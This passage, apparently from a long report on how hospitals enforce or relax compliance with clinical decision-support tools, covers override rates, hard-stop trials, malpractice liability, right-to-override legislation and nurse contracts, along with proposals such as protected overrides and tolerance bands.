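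Override rates in newer studies are no lower. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions and found an override rate of 79.8%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

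Clinicians sometimes dismiss alerts for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as running late or habit. Sittig and colleagues surveyed 110 primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente in the American Northwest. Of these, 80% said they were less likely to accept an alert when they were behind schedule, and 84% were at least 20 minutes behind at least some of the time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make dismissing alerts automatic, so that clinicians miss the real ones. A hospital could prevent some of these mistakes by making its doctors stop and respond, but this would further delay doctors who are already running late.

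Following a good tool only some of the time can also be worse than never using it. Suppose a tool recommends starting a new drug and then, a day later, halving the dose. A doctor who follows only the first recommendation leaves her patient on too high a dose of a drug that she would never have prescribed without the tool.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this with a tool that advises on a series of linked decisions. At each step the clinician follows the tool with probability θ and otherwise does what she did before the tool arrived. In one of their examples, with rewards losing half their value at each step, the total benefit to the patient is

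benefit = 0.5 + θ × (θ − 0.95).

The benefit is 0.50 without the tool and 0.55 with perfect compliance. It is 0.455 at 90% compliance and lowest, at 0.27, when clinicians follow slightly less than half of the advice. The hospital gains from this tool only if compliance is above 95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any compliance rate between 0 and 100%.

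This is a good argument for strictly enforcing some tools, but it applies only when decisions build on each other. If each decision stands alone, as with many drug alerts, partial compliance reduces the benefit proportionally and does no other harm. The result also depends on what clinicians do when they depart from the advice. When Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change one payoff in the example so that old habits make up for a flaw in the tool, 90% compliance gives 0.635 and perfect compliance still gives 0.55. The best result, 0.78, comes when clinicians follow about half the advice.

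The hospital can also change the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if a tool's designers account for the actual compliance rate when choosing its recommendations, higher compliance never hurts. However, their proof assumes that the tool models the patient correctly, which is usually what the clinician doubts. They also cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where workers often overruled the software's choice of box. Without any enforcement, the company changed its recommendations for the orders that workers were most likely to overrule, and overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

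### Why strict enforcement is dangerous

When a tool is wrong, enforcing it leads every doctor to make the same mistake. Suppose that doctors working alone mistreat 5% of patients, more or less at random, and that a tool gives the wrong advice for the 5% who are on dialysis. If everyone follows the tool, the number of mistakes stays the same, but every dialysis patient gets the wrong treatment, and asking a second doctor won't help because that doctor follows the tool too.

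Such faults occur in working systems. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission. If a patient comes in with a broken hip and was depressed years ago, nurses who are free to override the alert can ignore it, but they have to request the assessment if compliance is compulsory.

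Clinicians also override more selectively than the overall rates suggest. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but 60% when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before and 4% when the patient had not. They overrode fewer alerts for the patients who break the drugs down most slowly, who were at greater risk. Having taken a drug before without trouble is some reason to continue it, but doctors may also have been renewing old prescriptions without much thought, and a hard stop would have blocked both kinds of override.

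It is also unclear how much good many of these alerts do. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review based on a search to the end of 2024, O'Sullivan and colleagues describe the alerts' effect on patients as unproven. Only five of the 44 studies they found measured clinical outcomes. A hospital that enforces such an alert may be putting a lot of pressure on staff for very little benefit.

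### Comparing the two harms

Enforcement pays only if the extra wrong outputs that staff follow do less harm than the needless overrides it prevents would have done:

extra wrong outputs followed × harm of each < needless overrides prevented × harm of each.

In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, stricter enforcement led staff to follow 40 more wrong outputs and prevented 80 needless overrides. It was therefore worthwhile only if following a wrong output did less than twice as much harm as a needless override. The real limit is somewhat lower because enforcement has other drawbacks, such as the demands on clinicians' time and the loss of honest records.

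A limit of two may seem low for a tool that is right nine times out of ten. The reason is that the staff in the example were already good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They overrode 60% of the wrong outputs and only 10% of the right ones, so enforcement had more good overrides to destroy. The override rate fell by 40 percentage points for wrong outputs and by about 9 for right ones. In general,

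limit = (right outputs / wrong outputs) × (fall in override rate for right outputs / fall for wrong outputs).

The next table gives the limit for tools of different accuracy, meaning the share of outputs that are right for the patient.

| Tool's accuracy | Enforcement reduces both override rates equally | Enforcement reduces the rate for wrong outputs 4.5 times as much, as in the example |
|---|---|---|
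| 80% | 4 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 99 | 22 |

If a tool is 80% accurate and staff override it as selectively as in the example, enforcement does more harm than good, even if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A hospital that knows only its tool's accuracy could easily conclude that enforcement does more good than harm.

A hospital considering blocking all overrides can estimate the limit before it changes anything. The limit is the number of inappropriate overrides divided by the number of appropriate ones, because the block would prevent both. In the example, that is 90/60, or 1.5. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another, which puts the limit from about 0.03 to more than 9. In Riyadh, where about 87% of overrides were appropriate after weighting, the limit would be 0.15. A block there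 would do more good than harm only if following a wrong alert did less than about a seventh of the harm of an inappropriate override.

The harms are harder to estimate than the numbers of cases. Reviewers can grade how badly each mistake hurt the patient, or could have, but the hospital should compare the average harm rather than the harm of a typical mistake. If 99 unnecessary blood tests do almost nothing and one unnecessary infusion kills someone, the infusion accounts for nearly all the harm. The hospital should also apply the test separately to each kind of output, such as blood tests and fluids for sepsis.

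### Trials of strong enforcement

Two trials at the University of Pennsylvania tested different levels of enforcement on similar problems involving warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause bleeding. The first, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert that appeared when a doctor prescribed warfarin together with certain painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert, and the other got an ordinary passive one. Requiring a response did not make clinicians more likely to drop the order. They dropped it after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones.

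*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the second trial, which used what the researchers called a nearly hard stop. When a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin, a window said that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was the hospital's normal practice.

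This time the effect was large. Clinicians with the nearly hard stop did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had not received drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was not given it as a preventive treatment. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. At the outset, the same board had questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought the control group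 would lose out.

The harm test helps show why the result is hard to judge. If clinicians had responded to the 194 alerts as the control group did, they would have dropped about 26 orders. They dropped 111, so the nearly hard stop prevented about 85 reorders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, which works out to about 21 prevented reorders for each delay. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients. If the effect was similar for each patient, the stop spared about 23 of them the combination, or about 6 for each delay. Some of those 23 may still have received both drugs later by another route.

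The researchers did not count how many patients bled, so nobody knows whether avoiding six combinations was worth one delay. Strom and Schinnar themselves say that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. The ethics board had good reason to be cautious, but it could see the delays and not any bleeding that the alert prevented. According to Penn Medicine, the hospital then went back to having a pharmacist call, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

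Later research is more favourable to hard stops. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies. Three of the four that compared hard stops with alerts clinicians could get past found the hard stops more effective, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The same gap remains, because none of the four compared how often each kind of alert harmed patients.

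The review also found workarounds. At one site, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Doctors avoided the template, and the purpose appeared in the notes no more often than before. In another study, staff seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Sites where clinicians accepted hard stops had usually involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

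The most restrictive option is to remove a choice from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of this, mostly about laboratory tests, and testing and spending fell in all three. Laboratory tests are good candidates for strict limits because a doctor who needs an unlisted test can usually get it a little later. But fewer tests and lower spending don't rule out harm to patients.

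### Forcing clinicians to use a tool

An organisation can force clinicians to consult a tool and still let them reject its advice. Two Swiss hospital groups did this with a tool that recommends antibiotics, described in *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* (Catho, Centemero and colleagues, 2021). To order most antibiotics, a doctor had to state what she was treating, and the tool then displayed the local guideline. She could choose something else if she gave a reason. After three days the tool prompted her to review the prescription. Doctors mostly ignored this prompt, and for safety the tool didn't stop the drug when they did.

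The trial covered 24 wards, half of which got the tool along with feedback on their prescribing. This combination did not significantly reduce antibiotic use. After adjustment, patients who received antibiotics were on them for about as long in both groups. One reason is that compulsory use was incomplete. Doctors used the tool at least once for 76% of the patients who received antibiotics. In Geneva, they used it from the first day of treatment for only 59%. Many patients arrived from the emergency department already with a prescription. At first, doctors who wanted the tool's advice for these patients had to cancel the prescription and reorder it through the tool. Catho and colleagues later made its use compulsory for these patients too.

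The wards also used relatively few antibiotics to begin with, so there was less to improve. A set of American trials did better with a wider programme that included prompts at the moment of ordering. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* reports that hospitals with the programme used 17% to 27% less of the broadest antibiotics in the first days of treating cancer patients with infections. The prompts estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection, which a doctor may not know. The Swiss tool mostly repeated guidelines that doctors could already read in a booklet. Forcing people to look at a tool probably helps only to the extent that it gives them new information.

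### Malpractice law as outside enforcement

Clinicians may feel they must follow a decision aid even when their hospital doesn't enforce it, because they fear a lawsuit. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, which is what a competent professional would have done, and that this caused the injury. Courts have traditionally judged that standard by what other professionals do. So if nearly every doctor follows a tool, a doctor who overrides it may find it harder to show that she acted reasonably. Compliance would then raise the legal risk of overriding the tool, which would encourage more compliance even without enforcement by the hospital.

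Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau made an argument of this kind in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They predicted that once machines clearly diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law will come to require their use. Doctors and hospitals would then face heavy pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine. Eventually most of the records available for training new systems would contain machines' diagnoses, and doctors would be less able to check those diagnoses. A rule that made care safer at first could therefore end up making it less safe. They proposed changing the law so that doctors stay meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

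Their argument holds only if the machine is better than doctors and courts recognise this. Until then, a doctor can also be legally safer ignoring the tool. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in the same year that a doctor who gives standard care is usually safe, even if an AI recommended something unusual that would have worked better. Following the tool therefore protects a doctor legally mainly when it recommends standard care.

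Experiments suggest that jurors might be more flexible. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in the same way.

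Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a larger difference in 2025. They asked about 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it as well | 50% | 64% |
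| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |

Overriding a correct AI made the radiologist look considerably worse, but agreeing with a mistaken one gave little more protection than using no AI. The researchers also found that information about the AI's error rate could reduce the blame. A hospital that keeps good records of its tool's false alarms may therefore help its doctors defend their overrides.

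The earlier formula, *B*/(*B* + *b*), gives how sure a doctor would need to be before overriding the aid was in her own interest. If the share siding with the patient measures blame, *B* is 73 and *b* is 50 for the brain bleed, so the threshold is 59%. For the cancer it is about 55%. These thresholds put some pressure on doctors to comply, but much less than the 90% threshold in the earlier example. However, participants answered the survey alone and had not sat through a trial. Doctors may also fear lawsuits more than the odds justify.

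### Where liability discourages reliance

Doctors can also be held liable for following the tool. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, describes doctors as at risk both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. The paper is an essay and doesn't estimate how often either happens, but it explains why the threat of a lawsuit can push doctors toward or away from following a tool, depending on which mistake they expect to be sued for.

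A 2024 American rule bars health care providers who receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a tool that is less accurate for one group of patients. In the model, a doctor is liable if she follows the tool for a patient in that group and the treatment turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that treatment A is right for such a patient, and a tool that is 80% accurate recommends treatment B. Combining the two, the chance that B is right is

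(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%.

The clinician should follow the tool for the patient's sake. But if being wrong would harm her more than about 1.7 times as much as the right treatment would benefit the patient, she is better off ignoring it. A rule meant to protect these patients then denies them useful advice.

In Luan and colleagues' model, that changes if liability rises further. Doctors at first use the tool less, so the company that makes it invests in accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and doctors return to it. The model leaves out ordinary malpractice, and the pressure from liability may be weak in practice because federal agencies are under a presidential order to give this kind of discrimination case low priority.

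*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic that decides how much of the loss from a wrong diagnosis its doctors must bear. The doctors can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which is right 90% of the time, or take twice as long to make their own, which is right 95% of the time. A wrong diagnosis causes a loss of 2,000, and the extra effort of an independent diagnosis is equivalent to a loss of 60 for the doctor. Diagnosing independently reduces the average loss by 5% of 2,000, or 100, so doctors do it only if they bear more than 60% of the loss. In this example, the clinic does best by setting their share at 40%, which keeps them using the AI.

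So a clinic can raise compliance by protecting doctors from blame when the tool is wrong. A hospital that promises to defend anyone who followed its protocol does something similar, and staff may see that as support rather than enforcement. But Xiao assumes that the doctor working alone is more accurate. If the AI were more accurate, the same liability would push doctors towards it.

### Choosing a form of enforcement

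A hospital can estimate from a tool's accuracy how many wrong outputs enforcement could make staff follow. How many of those a clinician would have caught depends on what she can see that the tool cannot. If the harm is reversible, the hospital has time to correct the resulting mistakes.

Hard stops suit very few of a decision aid's outputs. Brian Strom, who led the Pennsylvania trials, told HCPLive in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, so a hard stop doesn't suit that combination. A call from a pharmacist is better, if the pharmacist can answer quickly.

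Compliance targets, bonuses and discipline are poor ways to make clinicians accept outputs, because they put as much pressure on clinicians to accept wrong outputs as right ones. They are safer when tied to a duty to look at the patient or the record, although the VHA got many more reviews by simply requiring them and gained nothing by adding a threat. A hospital should check the alert before deciding how strongly to enforce it. Sittig and colleagues report that, after their survey, Kaiser's leaders in the Northwest switched off all their reminders about routine preventive care for several weeks and brought them back with better logic.

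The table below suggests a starting point for each kind of output. Its percentages are rules of thumb, and a hospital that has measured both harms should use its own figures instead.

| Measured accuracy | What the clinician can see that the tool cannot | Harm from following a wrong output | Suggested enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, or measured before a major change to the tool | Anything | Any | None until reviewers have checked a sample |
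| Below 90% | Often decisive, such as a dialysis catheter | Hard to reverse, such as fluid in the lungs | A duty to assess the patient, with free choice of treatment |
| Below 90% | Often decisive | Easy to reverse, such as an extra blood test | A short reason for overriding, which someone reads |
| 90% to 99% | Sometimes decisive, such as an urgent need for the drug | Hard to reverse, such as a missed dose in a critically ill patient | A pharmacist or senior colleague calls, without blocking the order |
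| 90% to 99% | Sometimes decisive | Easy to reverse | A required reason, or second approval available within minutes |
| Above 99% | Almost never decisive | Much smaller than the harm from overriding, as with isotretinoin in pregnancy | A hard stop with an emergency way through |

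## Interrupting a harmful loop and checking that it has stopped

If a hospital relaxes a decision-aid rule that it has enforced too strictly, staff may keep complying out of habit, and a manager who sees high compliance may tighten the rule again. To stop the loop, the hospital has to weaken one of the links that sustain it and check that the link stays weak. It doesn't need to break the link. If the loop gain is 1.12, for example, halving managers' response to compliance lowers the gain to 0.56, and the growth levels off.

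Researchers have tested few of the possible interventions with clinicians, and hardly ever as a way to stop a loop:

| Intervention | Link it weakens | Tested in clinics? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected overrides | Fear of blame raises compliance | No, though some contracts include them |
| Taking compliance rates out of appraisals | Fear of blame raises compliance | No |
| Exception reporting | A target makes staff treat patients whom the treatment doesn't suit | Formerly used across UK general practice, for treatment standards |
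| Tolerance bands | High compliance leads to a tighter target | In use for English cancer waiting times, but not tested as a brake on tightening |
| Rules that lapse | Enforcement outlasts the reason for it | Only proposed, though hospitals have tried mass reviews of alerts |
| Independent review | Hidden errors make strict rules look safe | Used in research, not tested as a brake |
| Withholding outputs at random | Hidden errors make strict rules look safe | Yes, in temporary trials |
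| Judging before seeing the output | Automation bias raises compliance | Yes, in small studies |
| Regular unaided practice | Fading skill makes overrides worse | No, but aviation and nuclear power require it |

### Protected overrides

Protection lowers the blame a clinician expects if she overrides an output that turns out to be right. In the earlier formula, a nurse who had to fill in a form to override, and who faced nine times as much blame for a mistaken override as for mistaken compliance, needed to be 95% sure the output was wrong before overriding was in her interest. If protection makes the two kinds of blame equal but the form stays, she needs to be 75% sure. If the hospital also cuts the form to a few seconds, 50% is enough. So a hospital that promises not to punish overrides but keeps the paperwork loses much of the benefit.

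A hospital can write such a policy without waiting for a law. It should define good faith by steps a nurse can manage during a night shift, such as examining the patient, giving a short reason and arranging for someone to check the patient again. Staff also have to know about the policy and believe it. Melissa Beebe drew the blood even though UC Davis says its nurses were always free to refuse.

The most detailed American model is the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require employers to let health professionals override a decision aid's output "in a timely manner" when the professionals judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not dismiss them, worsen their schedules, deny them promotion or give them poor appraisals for doing so. Fines would be up to $76,987 per violation,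 and ten times that for repeat violations. The bill also covers people who make coverage decisions for health plans, which could include staff in jobs like those at naviHealth.

The bill has two gaps. A clinician would have to show that her employer acted because of the override, which is difficult if a poor appraisal cites something else. The bill also allows override data on named clinicians to be disclosed in malpractice cases, so a doctor who fears a jury would still have reason to. It is not law. LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), showed no progress beyond a Senate committee at the end of August 2026.

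California came closer when its legislature passed AB 2575, a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the bill would have required hospitals to tell staff that they were authorised to override a decision aid's output. An employee whose employer retaliated could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. According to CalMatters, the bill would also have prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the output.

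One version of the bill, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) analysed in April, also protected workers who complied with an output their employer had approved. This seems fair to a nurse whose hospital imposed the tool on her. But if neither mistake brings any blame, the only term left in the formula is the effort of overriding, so she has no selfish reason to override and the hospital would be relying entirely on her concern for the patient. That concern may be enough for most nurses on most days, but it is probably less reliable at the end of a long shift.

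Hospitals and doctors' groups opposed the bill. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that if an override harmed a patient, the clinician would be "insulated from remedial actions". His objection is reasonable because a hospital would struggle to deal with a nurse who is sincerely and repeatedly wrong if the test is the nurse's own judgement. A hospital's own policy can solve this by allowing retraining, but no penalty, when independent reviewers find a pattern of inappropriate overrides.

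Newsom praised the goals of the bills he vetoed and urged the legislature to return to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He did sign AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the law, health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent judgement when a decision aid informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Medical boards handle violations by physicians. The protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law, as the physician Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). An earlier Californian bill on the subject, LegiScan's *CA AB858*, passed the legislature in 2022 but did not become law either.

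Other states have mostly addressed different questions. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 health AI bills introduced in 2026 and 29 signed, in 20 states. Georgia prohibits insurers from using AI to issue a denial unless a licensed provider has reviewed and approved it, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial made for lack of medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation, the AMA reports. Like the Medicare Advantage rule, these laws govern the denial but not the pressure on staff who handle the case earlier.

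Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that disciplined staff for every override would arguably be denying them that authority, but neither article expressly forbids such discipline. Gan and Gan add that the Act does not specify how staff should keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

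These duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, so it probably applies to many clinical decision aids.

### The New York contracts and the Montefiore layoffs

Nurses can also bargain for protection. Nearly 15,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) went on strike at three hospital systems on January 12, 2026. The Montefiore agreement lets employees use their clinical judgement to override patient care decisions from AI or machine learning, according to Gothamist. Mount Sinai agreed to notify the union before introducing technology that affects nursing practice. Fortune (2026) reports that nurses at both systems ratified their contracts on February 11.

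NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses followed later that month. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), published on a website hostile to both the hospital and the union, quotes their contract. The contract lets nurses use their own judgement when they disagree with an AI recommendation. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith", ways to avoid the reduction.

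The Montefiore clause was soon in dispute. Twelve Montefiore nurses worked in utilisation review, reading patients' charts and arguing to insurers that the care was necessary. When they returned from the strike, they had to use software from Datavant. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that they thought it was meant to clear a backlog of cases, but that managers told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone. On May 28 the hospital wrote to all twelve to say their jobs would end in 45 days.

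NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) calls this a violation of the new contract. Montefiore replied that the union's account was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the software was a nonclinical program for handling paperwork, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). One of the nurses, Ajita Mathew, said managers had told them that Datavant wasn't AI, though Datavant's website describes it as an AI platform.

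The layoffs went ahead. The letters indicated that the last day would be July 12, but Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, gives it as September 1 in the Bronx Times piece *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients*. She writes that two doctors and the software took over the work. Apparently, no ruling on the union's claim had become public by early December.

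Montefiore could honour the override clause in full and still lay these nurses off, because the clause covers nurses who disagree with an output, and these nurses lost the jobs in which they might have disagreed. A union that wants to keep people in a position to override would need a separate promise, such as Shuler's demand that a licensed nurse keep the final review. It would also need a definition that covers products whether or not they count as AI. The Right to Override Act is broader in this respect. It covers any technology that supports decisions with algorithms or models, including those built on written guidelines.

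Nurses elsewhere are negotiating similar terms. In November 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) describes as a first. Kaiser Permanente's agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions gives workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026). Having a say before a tool is introduced may be more effective than a right to override it afterwards, but it is too early to compare them.

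### Taking compliance rates out of appraisals

A hospital can promise not to punish overrides and still show each nurse's override rate to the manager who writes her appraisal. National Nurses United argues in *Safeguards for A.I. in Health Care* (2026) that staffing systems and productivity monitoring push nurses to follow outputs against their judgement. The union was campaigning for AB 2575 at the time, but the Black Book survey results also suggest this. Johnson (2026), in *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient*, reports similar complaints from nurses who answer Kaiser's advice lines.

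The hospital cuts this link by removing names before the data reach line managers and reporting rates only for groups large enough to hide individuals. Clinicians can still see their own figures. Reviewers with no say over pay or promotion can look up the names if they find a dangerous pattern. The Right to Override Act would go further and ban sharing override data on anyone whose identity a reader could reasonably infer. On a small night shift, that might rule out even ward-level figures.

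By making this change, the hospital gives up individual feedback that may help clinicians respond to warnings. Penda Health showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues, and unresolved red warnings fell, although faster software may explain some of the fall. A hospital with a good tool and careless staff may want to keep individual feedback, and could have a colleague deliver it instead of a manager. The change can also fail if managers switch to another measure they can still see, such as how many minutes each nurse takes to give antibiotics after an alert.

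### Exceptions and tolerance bands

In 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework began paying UK general practices according to the share of their patients who received recommended care. Doctors could exclude a patient from the calculation if, for example, the treatment was unsuitable or the patient had ignored three invitations. This exception reporting let doctors meet a target without treating people who shouldn't have the treatment. Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016 and Wales later replaced it. England kept it, but in 2019 replaced exception reporting with "personalised care adjustments", which also let doctors exclude patients for whom a treatment was unsuitable.

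Doctors might exclude patients who would worsen their figures. Tim Doran and colleagues found in 2008 that the median English practice had excluded 5.3% of patients, and estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. Doctors excluded patients more often from targets for treatment than from targets for routine checks, as we would expect if they used exclusions honestly. There was also some gaming. Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma found evidence that Scottish practices excluded more patients after falling short of a payment threshold the year before.

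The scheme is the best evidence that clinicians with a financial reason to abuse exceptions mostly don't, although it enforced standards of care rather than software outputs, and the money went to practices. For a decision aid, the hospital would list common reasons an output may not apply, such as the patient being on dialysis when the output is a fluid order, and leave patients with those reasons out of the compliance rate. Reviewers should check a sample of the exclusions, and a reason that keeps coming up is a sign that the tool needs fixing.

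A tolerance band allows for exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Under England's cancer standards, hospitals should begin treatment within 62 days of an urgent referral for 85% of patients, and within 31 days of the decision to treat for 96%. The remainder allows for people who choose to wait, are too ill to start or need complicated tests. Even with this allowance, hospitals have missed the 85% standard nationally for about a decade. The allowance also leaves a hospital with little incentive to hurry once a patient has passed day 62.

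The band for a decision aid should be based on the tool's measured accuracy. Suppose reviewers find that 88% of a sepsis alert's outputs are right, and a ward gets 150 alerts a quarter. Staff who followed every right output and no wrong ones would average 88% compliance. The standard deviation is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 150), or about 2.7 points, so in most quarters chance alone would put their rate between 83% and 93%. Managers have no good reason to question a ward whose rate is within that range.

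The range also needs an upper limit, because a ward at 98% compliance must be following most of the aid's wrong outputs. Reviewers should look at that ward just as they would one at 75%. An upper limit also stops the target from ratcheting up, because beating it no longer counts as success. No hospital seems to have tested a range with both limits. It could fail if managers steer every ward to the middle of the range and treat that as the new target.

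### Rules that lapse, and reviewers who don't own the target

A hard stop can stay in place after everyone who remembers why the hospital installed it has left. One remedy is to give each enforcement rule an end date, perhaps a year away. The hard stop then turns back into an ordinary alert unless someone justifies keeping it with a new sample of overrides and accepted outputs, taken since the last major change to the tool.

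Hospitals have come close to making alert rules end by default. Kaiser temporarily switched off its preventive-care reminders in the Northwest. In 2022, Allison McCoy and colleagues described a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which clinicians reviewed 84 of its 419 alerts, and weekly firings fell by about 15%. Both cases suggest that hospitals find plenty to change when they re-examine their alerts, but neither organisation set its rules to expire automatically.

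Renewal can become a formality. In the late 1970s, many American states passed sunset laws, under which public agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Several states gave up on the reviews because they took a lot of work and closed few agencies. A hospital committee with forty rules to renew in an afternoon will probably renew them all. A harder problem is that the committee can't tell from compliance measured under a rule what staff would do without it. The hospital should relax the rule on a few wards some months before it expires, so that the committee can compare what staff do with and without it. Rules like the one against isotretinoin in pregnancy can have longer terms.

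People whose success depends on the target should not judge the evidence. A sepsis lead who has promised the board 95% compliance has a reason to see a borderline override as a mistake. American aviation separates the two roles. Pilots send confidential reports of their own errors to NASA, which has no power over their licences, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. The regulator tried to run the scheme itself in 1975, but handed it to NASA because pilots did not trust the regulator with their reports.

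A hospital could use reviewers from another department or exchange cases with a nearby hospital. The Right to Override Act would require a committee that meets every quarter and has at least as many non-managers as managers, but the committee could only advise. Reviewers have more effect if the hospital must publish their finding next to the compliance rate and give a reason for keeping a rule they advised against. The main weakness is that reviewers may often disagree, as they did at Penda and in Seoul, and a manager can then dismiss any result she dislikes.

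### Recovering lost evidence and skill

When nearly everyone follows a tool, the hospital has little evidence of what would have happened otherwise. It can recover some of that evidence by hiding a few outputs at random. The software still logs the score, but the clinician doesn't see it. If a tool produces 1,000 low-risk outputs a month and the hospital hides 5% of them, after a year it will have 600 patients whom the output did not influence, enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 2.4 percentage points.

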